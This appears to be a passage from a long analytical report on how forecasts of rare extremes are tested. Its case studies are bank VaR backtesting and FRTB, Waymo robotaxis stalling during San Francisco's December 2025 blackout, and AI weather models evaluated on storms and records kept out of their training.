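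The large banks were also making money. The backtest uses hypothetical results, which assume that a bank holds its end-of-day positions unchanged through the next day. Abboud and colleagues found that profits on new trades more than made up for the losses on existing positions, because customers traded so much. In 2008 trading had dried up, so banks can't rely on this happening in every crisis.

Under the 1996 framework, if a "major regime shift" in markets causes many exceptions for a single reason, supervisors might simply require the bank to update its model quickly. But the framework reserves this response for "the most extraordinary circumstances", because the penalty is meant to push banks to improve their models. A bank that expects to avoid the penalty in every crisis has less reason to pay for faster data. The campaign group AFREF (2020) objected more broadly to the capital relief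 of 2020, arguing that the biggest banks depended on government help far more than people acknowledged.

Supervisors were probably right to hold the multiplier down, given the risk to lending. Removing the exceptions from the count was harder to justify, because it made the backtest a test of ordinary days. This is the opposite of the forecaster's dilemma, in which testers look only at extremes. Supervisors could have waived the charge but kept the exceptions on record to judge which models had adapted fastest.

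Regulators have not waived the penalty every time since. Risk.net's *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports two exceptions each at BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank after the US tariff announcement of April 2025. Deutsche's count reached four, the highest still in the green zone. JP Morgan had three clusters of exceptions in a row, and its multiplier rose to 3.5, the level US rules set for six exceptions, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

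### Keeping an old crisis in the data

A VaR based on one year of data has the same weakness as the six-month window in Europe's tests of trading algorithms, because a crisis eventually drops out of the data. Capital requirements are then lowest after a long calm period, when a bank may have taken on the most risk. After 2008 regulators added stressed VaR, which applies the same calculation to the bank's current positions but takes market movements from the most stressful period on record. Before the pandemic, that almost always meant 2008. The main part of the requirement became

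capital = multiplier × (VaR + stressed VaR).

Suppose a bank's VaR is $10 million in calm markets and $40 million in a crisis, and its stressed VaR is $30 million. With a multiplier of 3, VaR alone would require $30 million of capital in calm markets and $120 million in a crisis, four times as much. Adding stressed VaR, with the same multiplier, raises these requirements to $120 million and $210 million. The bank then holds much more capital before the crisis, and its requirement rises by only 75% when the crisis comes.

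The next set of rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), replaces both numbers with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Unlike VaR, expected shortfall changes if the largest loss is $50 million instead of $14 million. The Basel Committee's *MAR33 Internal models approach* lets each bank decide the details of its model, within minimum standards. Abboud and colleagues explain that banks calculate expected shortfall only for stressed conditions, so a rise in current volatility should not by itself raise the requirement.

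This protects a bank against a crisis that resembles the one in its data. In 2020, however, the extra interest on five-year municipal bonds over a benchmark jumped by 0.52 percentage points in one day, compared with a 1-in-100 move of 0.14 points in 2007 to 2009. Hypothetical scenarios can also underestimate a crisis. In a severe scenario that the Federal Reserve published in February 2020, the same gap widened by 0.28 points over a quarter, but it actually widened by 2.15. For the cost of insuring corporate debt, the scenario was much harsher than what followed.

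Under the new rules in the Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach*, supervisors still backtest by counting exceptions to a 99% VaR, but the multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2. Each trading desk is also tested, and loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. Based on the Committee's probabilities from 1996, a desk with exceptions on 3% of days instead of 1% would stay within the limit of 12 about 96% of the time.

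### Where the rules stand in 2026

Few banks seem likely to use the new models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under FRTB, chose the standardised approach. Under that approach, banks calculate capital with formulas that supervisors set, so they need no model approval and face no penalty for exceptions.

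Regulators have been loosening or postponing the modelling rules. In May, a US proposal for softer rules had no implementation date (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). The European Commission planned permanent changes to match the US proposal, according to *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026). Bautzer (2026) found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that temporary EU relief granted in June did little to encourage modelling.

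A&O Shearman's summary of the *Draft Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) describes a British plan not to apply the new model requirements during 2027. Devasabai (2026) reported in *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* that the Bank of England was studying the American and European proposals before settling its own version. By November, risk managers expected the reforms to increase modelling only slightly, on a limited number of desks, as Wilkes (2026) reported in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*.

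The standardised approach works as a fallback for the whole industry. It can't fail a backtest, but every bank that uses it applies the same formulas, so a risk the formulas understate goes uncovered at all those banks at once.

### Losses larger than any on record

A bank can estimate a 1-in-100-day loss from its own data, but not a 1-in-10,000-day loss, which comes about once in 40 years. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For many kinds of data, losses above a high threshold u approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

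P(loss > x, given loss > u) = (1 + ξ × (x − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how far losses typically run past the threshold. The shape ξ describes how slowly the probability falls as losses get larger, and a higher ξ means a heavier tail. If losses exceed the threshold on a share s of days, the loss that the bank exceeds with daily probability p is

x = u + (σ / ξ) × ((s / p)^ξ − 1).

Suppose the threshold is 3% of the portfolio, losses exceed it on 2% of days, and the scale is 1%. For the 1-in-10,000-day loss, s / p is 0.02 / 0.0001 = 200. If ξ is 0.1, the loss is 3 + 10 × (200^0.1 − 1), or about 10% of the portfolio.

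| How often a loss exceeds this level | Shape 0.1 | Shape 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 10.0% | 16.0% |

The two shapes give almost the same 99% VaR, so the Basel backtest can't distinguish between them. Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond that VaR, separates them a little better, at 4.9% with the lighter tail and 5.5% with the heavier one.

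Estimating the shape parameter ξ directly takes a lot of data. With k losses above the threshold, its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ) / √k. Ten years of trading give 50 such losses in this example. If the estimate is 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. Even with the scale fixed at 1%, the 1-in-10,000-day loss could then be anywhere from 7.5% to just over 50%. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 on either side of the estimate would take more than 30 years of data, and longer if the losses come in clusters.

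Lowering the threshold would add losses to the sample, but the formula is only reliable for high thresholds. Pooling data from several markets helps less than it seems to, because markets tend to crash together.

### Why scoring rules cannot assess the tail

Scoring the forecasts would not identify the true shape of the tail, even with unlimited data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any scoring function, a forecaster who states a wrong shape can have an expected score at least as good as one who states the true shape.

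The proof uses a mixture of two distributions. With probability λ, a day's loss comes from a distribution with a shape of 0.3, and otherwise it comes from one with a shape of 0.1. The mixture has a shape of 0.3 however small λ is, because the heavier-tailed distribution produces nearly all of the very largest losses.

No score can always favor the true shape. Suppose one did. A forecast of 0.1 would then score better than a forecast of 0.3 when λ is 0, and worse when λ is 1. The expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of those two cases, so the advantage shifts gradually from one forecast to the other as λ rises, and the two tie at some λ in between. But the true shape at that λ is already 0.3, so the forecast of 0.3 should score strictly better there, which contradicts the tie.

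Having forecasters state a full probability distribution doesn't solve the problem. If the truth is the lighter tail and a forecaster uses the mixture instead, a proper score penalises the mistake by at most

λ / (1 − λ) × D,

where D is the penalty for forecasting the lighter tail when the heavier one is true. With λ at 0.001, the penalty is at most about a thousandth of D, although the forecast has the wrong shape. The result covers all proper scores with finite averages, including those that give extra weight to the tail, such as the threshold-weighted score for electricity demand.

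Brehmer and Strokorb note, however, that banks rarely need the shape of the tail for its own sake. They use it to estimate a high quantile or an expected shortfall. Scores can assess both, provided that expected shortfall is scored together with VaR. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on machine-learning forecasts, notes that judging rare events can still take very large samples.

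In the example above, a bank that assumed a shape of 0.1 would expect a 10% loss once in 40 years. If the true shape were 0.3, losses that large would come about once in nine years. The bank would still have a 31% chance of getting through a decade without one.

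## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other US cities. When a car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it can send a request for advice to a remote worker. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that this fallback failed.

Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. The table combines the utility's times with those that Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that license robotaxis.

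| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 1:09 p.m. | The utility's main outage begins |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks. Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for advice rise far above the usual level, and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and works faster to park or recall its cars |
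| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Waymo doesn't explain why the requests surged two hours after the outage peaked. The sun set at about 5 p.m., which may have made dark intersections harder to judge. The company also may not have decided on its own to pull its cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had called Waymo's chief executive about blocked emergency vehicles and asked for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

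Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car. Some of these stops were ordinary traffic delays, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, gives the number of stops as the number of cars when it writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

Even so, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and spent long periods on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

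### How a backlog stops competent cars

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. They passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but sometimes a car sent a request to a remote worker and waited for confirmation before going. Waymo introduced this check in its early days and says it worked in smaller outages.

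An example with invented numbers shows how the check can fail in a large blackout. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers and each answer takes two minutes, so the workers can answer 600 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car asks once every four hours, for a total of 200 requests an hour. If the cars ask independently, the hourly total will almost never exceed 250.

In a blackout, each moving car meets a dark signal every ten minutes. If it asks at one signal in four, the fleet would send

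800 × 6 × 1/4 = 1,200 requests an hour,

twice as many as the staff can answer. The queue grows, but stopped cars don't ask new questions, so it levels off once the cars still moving send only 600 requests an hour. With N for the number of cars, c for the requests that the staff can answer per hour, and r for the requests that each moving car makes per hour,

stopped cars = N − c / r, and average stop = stopped cars / c.

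Here r is 1.5, so 400 cars are stopped for an average of 40 minutes. The formula applies only when requests exceed what the staff can handle.

| Situation | Requests per hour if no car had to wait | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 200 | 7 | 2 minutes |
| Blackout, cars ask at 1 signal in 10 | 480 | 17 | 2 minutes |
| Blackout, cars ask at 1 signal in 4 | 1,200 | 400 | 40 minutes |
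| Blackout, cars ask at 1 signal in 2 | 2,400 | 600 | 60 minutes |

Half the fleet ends up stopped even if each car can cross three of every four signals without asking a question. About 310 cars would already be stopped after an hour. Testing any single car would reveal nothing wrong, because each one drives as well as it did the day before. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

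Doubling the staff would just about solve the problem in this example, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Halving the number of requests the cars send would work equally well and cost much less, provided the omitted requests were unnecessary.

### Blocked cars and lost signals

More staff would help less if cars were blocking one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. If five cars are in a line and a worker answers the last one first, that car still can't move because the others are in its way. Smith suspects that robotaxi companies sort and assign requests badly, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Stopped cars also slow the traffic around them and may create new situations in which other cars request help, much as forced sales trigger further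 sales in a market crash.

More staff wouldn't help a car without a connection. Axios reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and several experts suspected that cars had lost contact with the remote workers. Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. Most cars eventually drove on, which fits Waymo's account but doesn't rule out temporary gaps in coverage. A fallback that depends on the mobile network can fail in the same power cut that turns off the traffic lights.

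Smith has long argued that the industry's definition of a safe stop should set a minimum standard. He would arguably not classify a car as fully able to handle its own failures if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. Pulling over also has a practical advantage, because a car waiting at the curb doesn't need a quick answer. In the example, 400 cars waiting there would annoy passengers but block far fewer ambulances.

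### Waymo's changes and the earthquake question

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars notified of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

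Marking the region resembles the break that French forecasters entered by hand on the first day of lockdown, because in both cases a person supplies the one fact that the system is slow to work out. But some of the confirmation checks that the change removes may have been useful. If remote workers used to stop one car in 1,000 from entering an intersection at the wrong moment, the change removes that protection on the day when intersections are most chaotic. Waymo's filing doesn't give the share of requests in which a worker told the car to wait, and no later blackout on the same scale seems to have tested the change.

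Critics mainly complain that Waymo should have prepared for a blackout. "California loses power all the time," Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios. Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a coauthor had proposed that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in emergency simulations. Koopman wants "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. He and Cummings would also require extra permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size.

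The queue supports their point about size. With 200 cars instead of 800, the same 20 workers could have answered every question in the blackout. So if a company adds cars faster than staff, it can lose its ability to cope with a blackout even though its ordinary performance stays the same.

An earthquake could also damage roads, close bridges and cut mobile coverage for days. Big earthquakes are far too rare for a clean record to prove that a fleet is ready for one, but a company can test some of its preparations in advance. On a quiet night, it could send its remote staff double the requests recorded on 20 December, switch off some of the connections and measure how long the cars would have waited. This would test the remote support that failed in the blackout, though not how the cars handle rubble.

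Outsiders can't do the calculation. In January, Waymo declined to give regulators the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still refused to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, the most important number for analyzing the queue. Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address.

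### Floods and fireworks in 2026

Most of Waymo's emergencies soon after the blackout involved water. On 25 December, five days after the blackout, it paused service in San Francisco because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio made the opposite mistake from the cars in the blackout. It detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, but it only slowed down and kept going, and the flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The report filed with the federal road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), describes an interim remedy that kept cars off fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix. In May it paused service in Atlanta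 after an incident with another empty car, while it worked on detecting flooded roads (Quartz, 2026).

The Fourth of July was an easier test than the blackout in one respect, because Waymo knew the date in advance. Dozens of its cars still got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A battery charged for a normal evening can run out in a long traffic jam, and a car that loses power makes the jam worse.

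On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded several San Francisco streets. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but suspended service only at about 11 a.m. By then one of its cars had blocked one of the few passable lanes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes a passenger who spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over more than ten times. He could no longer reach customer support and guessed that too many people were calling. His guess is weak evidence that a shared service was overloaded again. In January, Waymo had argued against a required response time for customer support, saying there was no sign of unreasonable waits in general.

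Waymo stopped service before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports a pause from 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of heavy rain and the year's highest tides. Pausing early is the safest fallback for the streets, and it works when forecasters can predict the event. It wouldn't work for an earthquake or a substation fire, when hundreds of cars would already be on the road. If a city depended on robotaxis, a pause would also leave people without transport in an evacuation.

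In November, California's regulators temporarily banned Waymo from freeways over a different problem, after its cars entered construction zones and one tried to pass police vehicles setting up a roadblock. Waymo then issued two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles and were issued partly because the cars did not always stay stopped when police signaled by hand. Officers directed traffic at some dark intersections during the December 2025 blackout, so a fleet that crosses such intersections with fewer confirmation checks has to obey hand signals reliably.

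### Simulating a tornado or a flood

Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, but few of those miles were in floods or large blackouts. The company therefore tests its software over billions of simulated miles. Replaying a recorded drive has the same weakness as replaying a day's trades. If the simulated car leaves the recorded route, the recording has no images of what it would see.

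Waymo (2026) describes the Waymo World Model, a generative model that fills in the missing views. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to generate scenes a user can move through. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar, the car's laser measurements of distance. As the simulated car moves, the model generates what the car's sensors would detect next.

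Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road and other vehicles, or set the state of the traffic lights. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The general videos provide information about events the fleet has never encountered, which extends the pooling of data well beyond other cities or products.

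Waymo presents these scenes as evidence of realism, but doesn't report whether practice in them reduces failures on the road. The San Antonio car drove into a flood about two months after Waymo published its simulated one. The simulations may have prevented other failures, and the recall report doesn't mention the simulations. But the San Antonio car had detected the water and drove on. A realistic picture of a flood can train a car to recognize water, but to learn when to stop, the car also needs a simulation that gets the water's depth and force right.

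To predict the blackout's traffic jams, a simulation would have needed hundreds of cars, a limited number of remote workers and a busy hotline. Simulating one car at one dark intersection, even perfectly, would not have been enough, because the cars could usually cross such intersections. Realistic images would have been unnecessary, since even the short calculation above shows the danger.

Waymo could use the blackout to check how well its simulations match real driving. It could simulate the intersections its cars crossed on 20 December, with that day's software, and compare how often the simulated and real cars requested help. If the simulated cars requested help at 5% of dark signals and the real ones at 25%, the simulation would be too easy. More than 7,000 crossings are plenty for that comparison, though they all come from one blackout in one city.

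## Weather and flood models tested on extremes kept out of their training

PJM's models underestimated electricity demand in December 2022, when severe cold coincided with a holiday, a combination missing from their training data. The missing examples may have caused the error, but such days may also be hard for any model to forecast. One storm isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. Weather researchers can separate the two effects by retraining the same model without certain examples and measuring what changes.

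A hold-out test of extremes removes the largest events from the training data and then tests the model on such events. It needs at least three copies of the model. One copy trains on all the data and another on everything except the strong storms. Removing storms also leaves less data, so a third copy loses the same number of ordinary examples instead. All three then forecast the same storms from the same starting conditions. A difficult storm is difficult for every copy, so the effect of the missing extremes is

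error without the strong storms − error without as many ordinary examples.

Tests on real record-breaking weather lack this comparison. They also don't show whether an event that was new to one place closely resembled events from other places in the training data.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes an early example from 2019. Scher and Messori trained a neural network on a simple chaotic mathematical system. The network reproduced the system's motion almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very badly in any part they had removed from the training data.

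### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA, on tropical cyclones kept out of its training in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whereas traditional models calculate the weather from the physical equations for air, heat and water. FourCastNet takes a snapshot of the global atmosphere, predicts the snapshot six hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input.

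Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at the center. The team removed from the training data every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms of Category 3 and above. The team then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

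| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Storms strengthen, but somewhat too little |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms everywhere | Storms barely get below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific | Storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | Storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

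The team trained each version five times from different random starting points and ran each network from 51 slightly different initial conditions, for 255 forecasts per storm. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in 24 hours. When the training data was complete or missing a random quarter, nearly all the forecasts showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When the training data left out the strong storms, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on this last version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

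Over all 20 storms, the version trained without strong storms had some success for about a day, until the real pressure approached 988 hPa. After that, its storms almost stopped strengthening. Their pressure fell about 8 hPa below that of the strongest tropical storm in the training data, less than half the way to 970 hPa. When the team started the forecasts later, with the storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation was becoming unstable.

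The usual scores would not have revealed any of this. All three versions were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. They even forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well.

Strong storms in other oceans partly made up for the missing ones, much as Uber's network learned about one city's Christmas from other cities. When trained without strong Western Pacific storms, FourCastNet did about as well as the full version on three of the 13 test storms there. The evidence for the Atlantic is weaker because only four test storms formed there, according to the study's supporting information. Atlantic storms also made up only about 9% of the removed snapshots, so the version trained without them had lost little data.

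Even without strong tropical cyclones, FourCastNet's training data contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. The model couldn't combine the low pressures of these storms with the behavior of tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapor, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two types.

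The experiment covers one kind of event and one fairly old model, which the team chose partly because newer ones need much more computing to train. Even so, each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors. ERA5 also understates the strength of strong storms, and one of the 20 test storms exists only in ERA5, because of an error in the physics-based model behind it. These limits affect all the versions equally, so they don't explain the gap between them. But the experiment doesn't show whether a newer model would fail by as much.

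### Dubai's rain and storms from elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, Dubai's airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33 mm in the training data.

GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, forecast 55 mm of rain in Dubai five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by the team behind the cyclone test, considers two explanations. GraphCast might have extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai, or it might have learned from equally heavy rain in similar storms elsewhere, which the team calls translocation. Many such storms occur between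 20 and 50 degrees north.

Retraining GraphCast from scratch would have taken too much compute, so researchers briefly fine-tuned the existing model on altered data. They capped 12-hour rainfall at 30 mm in similar storms outside Dubai and left Dubai's data unchanged. The model's rainfall forecast for Dubai in April 2024 then fell to just above 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed across 72 test dates.

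This is strong evidence that rain in other places determined the forecast for Dubai. However, capping the rainfall is a harsher intervention than removing the storms, because it trains the model on false examples in which such storms never bring more than 30 mm. A hold-out test only leaves the storms out. The result therefore doesn't show what GraphCast would have forecast without data on those storms.

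GraphCast did worse on five even wetter storms from 2020 to 2023, which brought about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. Its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though the training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm.

Part of the reason is that these models are trained to minimize squared error. Suppose 90 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighboring towns, each equally likely. A forecast of 90 mm for the first town and none for the second has a squared error of 0 if it is right. If it is wrong, it misses by 90 mm in both towns, for a total squared error of 16,200. The average is 8,100. A forecast of 45 mm for both towns is always wrong by 45 mm in each, but its total squared error is only 4,050. Training therefore favors the blurred forecast.

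The blurring gets worse in longer-range forecasts, where the location of the rain is less certain. FuXi, another AI model, forecast only about 25 mm of rain for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Its training data were the same for both forecasts, so missing examples can't explain the low five-day forecast.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Actual record-breaking weather provides many more test cases than a hold-out experiment. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each land cell of a fine grid. They then collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 of the temperatures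 tested was a heat record. These heat records are not independent, because a single heat wave can break records in thousands of neighboring cells.

Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all of 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at nearly all lead times. The results for 2018 were similar.

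The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if that record were a soft ceiling on their forecasts. For example, a model that never forecasts above an old record of 38°C will be at least 1 degree too low on a 39°C day and at least 4 degrees too low on a 42°C day. This tendency was much weaker in HRES for heat and wind records, and its error for cold records stayed nearly constant.

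Testing models only on records that occurred can reward a model that forecasts records too often, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma, so Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms. When HRES and GraphCast caught the same share of records, a smaller share of HRES's record forecasts were false alarms.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with newer AI models. GenCast and FGN, both from Google DeepMind, each produce an ensemble of several dozen different forecasts for the same day. The share of forecasts that exceed a record is the estimated probability that it will be broken. Wessel and colleagues compared the two models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022, again using 1979 to 2017 to define records. They also tested the ECMWF ensemble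 with a simple statistical correction fitted to its past errors.

| Ensemble | Improvement in probability score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, uncorrected | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction closed the gap in missed records, so a known tendency to produce too narrow a range of temperatures accounted for much of the uncorrected ensemble's problem. It didn't close the gap in the probability score, partly because the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

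### Averages and single forecasts

Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison treated two different kinds of forecast as equivalent. Suppose tomorrow has a 20% chance of 41°C and an 80% chance of 36°C, and the record is 40°C. A model trained to minimize squared error would forecast the average, 37°C, which is below the record, even if it had the odds exactly right. Each run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, and one run in five would reach 41°C.

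This can explain why the AI models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors when records occurred. If tomorrow does reach 41°C, the average is 4 degrees too low. A single run with the same odds is right one time in five and 5 degrees too low otherwise, so its root-mean-square error is

√(0.8 × 5²) ≈ 4.5 degrees.

The average still does slightly better. HRES must therefore have had better information about those days or tended to forecast higher temperatures. In the 2022 data, its forecasts were warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, which fits either explanation. Its advantage over the AI models in 2020 was also largest for forecasts a short time ahead, when the range of possible outcomes is narrow and averaging changes the forecast least. So the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested probably had a weakness in addition to the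 effect of averaging.

The results also depend on which dataset defines a record. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. GenCast and FGN, which had trained further on the operational analysis, clearly led in tests against it but had mixed results against ERA5. Both AI models led again when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither had trained on directly. FGN's probability score for records was 10% better than the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours.

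The newer AI ensembles therefore seem to be the better choice for record heat, based on one year of evidence. This is compatible with the cyclone experiment because Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones everywhere, whereas a global model can have many examples of heat that London has never experienced. A July record in London might be an ordinary afternoon temperature in Seville. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

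### Right place, wrong strength

AI models were good at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones in 2025 and worse at predicting their strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN and GenCast on storms of at least hurricane strength from all oceans. FGN gave the true positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, and GenCast did so for 78%. The average scores imply that FGN's probability density at the true position was typically about 2.5 times ECMWF's.

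But both AI models made the strongest winds too weak at short and medium distances, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. The hold-out test had shown the same difference between path and wind forecasts, with FourCastNet forecasting paths well even without strong storms in its training data. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone aren't rare. AI models can lose their advantage when the path itself is rare. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on storm tracks overall from 2020 to 2024, but not on sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

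ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, so missing examples may not be the main cause of the weak winds in 2025. More storms from ERA5 would have the same flaw. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI models' storm strengths stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data.

The cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 is a similar case on land. Messori and colleagues report that AI models predicted its arrival better than physics-based models three to four days ahead, but didn't reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across it. The better timing would have helped a grid operator, since the cold reached Texas's cities hours earlier than ERCOT had forecast.

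Results from individual storms don't show which type of model is better. For the Texas freeze of February 2021, one study in the review found that the AI model Aurora matched a physics-based model one day ahead but did worse at seven days. Another found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast outperformed HRES at several distances. Physics-based models can also miss extremes badly. During Hong Kong's rainstorms of August 2025, ECMWF's model forecast a highest daily rainfall near the city of less than 100 mm, mostly 50 to 70 mm, which *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) describes as the wrong order of magnitude.

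### Floods above a network's ceiling

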